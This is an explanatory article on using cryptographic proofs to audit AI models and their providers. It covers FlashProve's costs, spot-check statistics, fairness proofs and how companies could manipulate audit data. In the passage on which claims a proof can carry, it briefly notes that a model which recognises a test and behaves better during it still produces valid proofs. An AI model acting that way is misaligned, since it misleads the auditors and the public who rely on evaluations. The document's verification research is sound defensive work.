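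Whole-number arithmetic also changes the model slightly, because the company has to round. When the researchers rounded every division down, three image classifiers lost about 10 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Rounding to the nearest whole number recovered most of that loss, and the final models were within 0.7 points of normally trained ones.

ZkAudit hides the weights and the data but not the architecture, which AI companies often regard as a trade secret. The published commitments also show how many items the company trained on. Each answer reveals some information about the data, so a long series of well-chosen questions could expose much of it. The company can refuse a question for this reason, which gives it some control over the audit's scope, much as pymetrics had when it agreed with its auditors on which fairness rule to test.

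The copyright audit shows what is new about the method. The company proves both that no committed image resembles the protected one and that the weights came from the committed images. If it had trained on the protected image but left that image out of the commitment, the training proof would fail. The company could still train a second model on the protected image and give that model to customers. To rule this out, it would have to prove which model produced each answer.

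### FlashProve and the cost of a proof

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider commits to its weights and supplies a proof that those weights produced a given answer. With this proof, a customer could detect a routing service that had substituted a cheaper model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that an evaluator could also confirm that the model it tested is the one the provider serves.

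The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes, and the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) reports that a single GPU then produced proofs for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about 223 seconds. Each proof was about 19 MB. Checking one took 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, without access to the weights.

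A proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. That is far below the usual overhead of more than 1,000 times reported in May 2026 by *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a researcher's note on a talk. The only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). That test ran on a much less powerful machine, so better hardware accounts for some of the difference.

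FlashProve is already fast enough for some audits. If an evaluator asked 3,000 short questions and wanted a proof of every answer, one GPU producing 24 proofs every 223 seconds would finish in under eight hours. To prove every answer that a commercial chatbot gives, however, the provider would need at least 70 more GPUs for each one it now uses.

The prototype has other limits that matter to an auditor. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and works only if the model always picks the highest-scoring next token. Commercial chatbots usually add some randomness, and an AI agent may work through hundreds of thousands of tokens. FlashProve also proves the answers of a whole-number version of the model, and these may sometimes differ from the answers of the version customers use. The proof arrives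 after the answer, so a user may act on a tampered answer before discovering the tampering. Like ZkAudit, FlashProve does not hide the model's architecture.

*Sable* (2026) aims to remove the mismatch in arithmetic by proving the exact calculation that its own serving software performs. It took 92 seconds to produce a proof for about 4,000 tokens. It does not yet have a zero-knowledge mode, so a company with secret weights could not rely on it.

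A mistake in the software could undermine a proof even if the mathematics is right. Anthropic's Claude helped build FlashProve, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote computer-checked proofs of the main security guarantees in the language Lean. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the software people run all match. A bug in the verifier could let a false answer through. A bug in the program that makes the proofs could not make a correct verifier accept one, but it might leak information about the weights, so the company also has reason to want careful checking.

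Companies have another reason to adopt such proofs voluntarily. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about verifying AI development, points out that proofs would help a developer detect insiders who tampered with its models. Anthropic nevertheless described its release as "intermediate progress" and has not announced plans to use FlashProve commercially.

Proving how a company trained a model is much harder. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters. In one configuration, each step took 16.8 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take almost two days. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles language models with up to 13 billion parameters by testing the outcome of training with 512-token challenges. Each challenge took 16 to 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check.

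Nobody has come close to proving the full training of a frontier model. Even with no more overhead than FlashProve's, proving a $100 million training run would take over $7 billion of extra computing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the cost of producing proofs as the main obstacle and suggests specialised hardware to reduce it.

### Spot checks

An auditor can save most of the cost by demanding proofs for only a random sample of answers. Suppose a company has committed to 100,000 answers and falsified 5% of them. Each answer the auditor picks has a 95% chance of being honest, so the chance that 60 random picks include no false answer is

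0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%

The auditor would therefore catch the company about 95% of the time. If a proof costs 72 times as much as an answer, 60 proofs cost as much as 4,320 answers and add about 4% to the company's computing bill for the 100,000 answers.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The company committed to all its answers before it could know which ones the auditor would pick.
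- The auditor picks at random, and every answer is equally likely to come up.
- The company cannot produce a valid proof of a false answer, and the auditor counts a refusal or a "technical problem" as a failure.
- The committed answers are the ones that users received.

Users can help with the last of these by asking the company to show that an answer they have kept is in its Merkle tree.

A spot check is much weaker against rare cheating. If the company falsified one answer in 1,000, an auditor who checked 60 would miss every false one 94% of the time, and would need about 3,000 proofs to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Sometimes a company needs to falsify very little. In the earlier example of a lending model, altering two of 400 answers was enough to pass a fairness audit, and an auditor who checked 60 would miss both 72% of the time. With so few answers, the auditor should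 demand proofs for all 400.

Training is the hardest case for spot checks. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes an early system, VeriML, in which the company commits to the state of the model at intermediate points and later proves a random selection of steps. This would catch a company that skipped a tenth of the training to save money, but the few steps that might matter could still go unchecked, so it would almost certainly miss a company that slipped harmful data into a few steps out of a million.

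*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a single answer by sampling the calculation that produced it. The company commits to the calculation's intermediate numbers, and the verifier asks to see those along a few random paths. On models that included Llama-2-7B, this cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. But the verifier sees the numbers it asks for, so the method protects secrets less well than a full zero-knowledge proof. It may also miss an error that affects only a small part of the calculation.

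*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* recommends full proofs for on-demand audits, where the verifier trusts only cryptography and wants evidence that others can recheck later. It recommends sampling for services that handle many requests, and enclaves if everyone is willing to trust the hardware.

### Proofs of fairness

A company could also use a proof to show that a secret hiring model treats groups fairly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Confidential-PROFITT that does this for decision trees. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of questions, such as whether they have three years of experience and whether they passed a test. The company trains the tree under a fairness constraint, which might rule out questions that separate men from women too sharply. It then proves that it kept to the constraint, without revealing the tree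 or the training data.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) instead applies proofs to a finished model. The company runs its secret model on a dataset and publishes the result, such as an accuracy score or an impact ratio (a measure of bias), with a proof that the model it committed to produced that result. Job applicants could then verify the published figure themselves, whereas readers of ORCAA's report on HireVue had to trust ORCAA's statement that the assessments met the four-fifths rule.

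The main objection is that a valid proof about hand-picked or invented data establishes nothing about real applicants. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs at a company, and its model selects 150 of the men and 75 of the women. The impact ratio is 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold. The company then commits to the records of only 200 men and 200 women, including 60 from each group whom the model selected. The impact ratio in this set is 1.0, and the company can produce a valid proof of that figure, which any verifier will accept.

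Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against manipulated data. They write that a complete audit of Twitter's recommendations would also require evidence that the input data was valid and that the company had prepared it correctly for the model. They suggest adding proofs that the company retrieved the right records from a committed database and processed them properly. These proofs would protect the data between the database and the model, but would not show that the database was accurate.

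### Authentic data

One fix is to have data signed at its source. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. If an independent test centre signed each applicant's results, the company could prove that every record in its audit had a valid signature, without showing the records. It could no longer invent applicants or change their scores without the test centre's help. The fix works less well for companies like HireVue and pymetrics, which collect data through their own interviews and games and so would be signing the data used to audit them.

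Signatures do not stop a company from leaving records out, which is how the company with 1,000 applicants cheated. The test centre could also publish the number of results it had signed, and the company would have to prove that it had used them all. Applicants could also check for themselves if each received a receipt and could confirm that their record was in the company's Merkle tree. If the company had left out 5% of applicants, and 60 applicants chosen at random from the whole pool checked, the chance that nobody noticed would again be about 4.6%. In practice, the applicants who checked would not be a random sample, and a company might guess who was likely to check.

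Another precaution is to make the company commit to its records every day, before it knows what an auditor will ask. The company could still falsify records from the start, but it would have to do so without knowing which lies would be useful.

An auditor can avoid much of the problem by supplying the test data. The company first commits cryptographically to its model. The auditor then sends made-up applications, and the company proves that the committed model produced the answers it returns. However, the made-up applicants may differ from the people who actually apply.

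None of these repairs shows that a signed record is true. An applicant may have given the wrong information, and a dishonest source can sign a false record, as Wirecard's trustee could have done.

### Which claims a proof can carry

A zero-knowledge proof gives assurance about "a precisely specified computation", as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* puts it. Of the five kinds of audit claim, a test result fits this description best. A company can prove that a committed model gave certain answers to certain questions and that a certain program scored them. The public can check this without trusting the company or the auditor, provided someone competent has read the scoring program. If people grade the answers instead, the proof covers only the answers.

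A proof can support a claim about a property of a system, but usually cannot establish it alone. After 3,000 clean tests with valid proofs, the auditor knows that the company did not alter the answers, but the tests have the same statistical limits as they would without the proofs. If a model recognises a test and behaves better during it, the proofs will still be valid.

A cryptographic proof can cover only the data a company has committed to. A company can prove that none of the 1,020 images in a committed set resembles a protected one, but such a proof cannot show that it has no other images. The same limit applies to a proposal to use FlashProve to police a slowdown in AI development. Regulators would ask a company to prove that its chips were answering users' requests instead of training a stronger model. As 孙 points out, such proofs show that the company answered the requests, but cannot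 rule out that it was also training another model. Regulators would need another source to tell them how many chips the company had and how busy they were.

Most company practices are not computations. Training is an exception, since a company can in principle prove that it followed a set procedure on committed data. But suppose a company has promised that a senior manager will review the safety evidence before each release. A cryptographic proof could show that a file contains the manager's signed approval, dated before the release, but not that the manager read the evidence or felt free to say no.

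An overall judgement of risk is harder still. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that an audit needs a predefined baseline, and nobody has agreed on one for catastrophic risk. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk emerges from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and how a company governs itself, not from models alone. To express METR's judgement of Anthropic's July models as a computation, someone would have to put numbers on things like how likely staff are to act on a warning, and choose a formula to combine them. A proof could show that Anthropic had calculated the result correctly, but people would still disagree about the numbers and the choice of formula.
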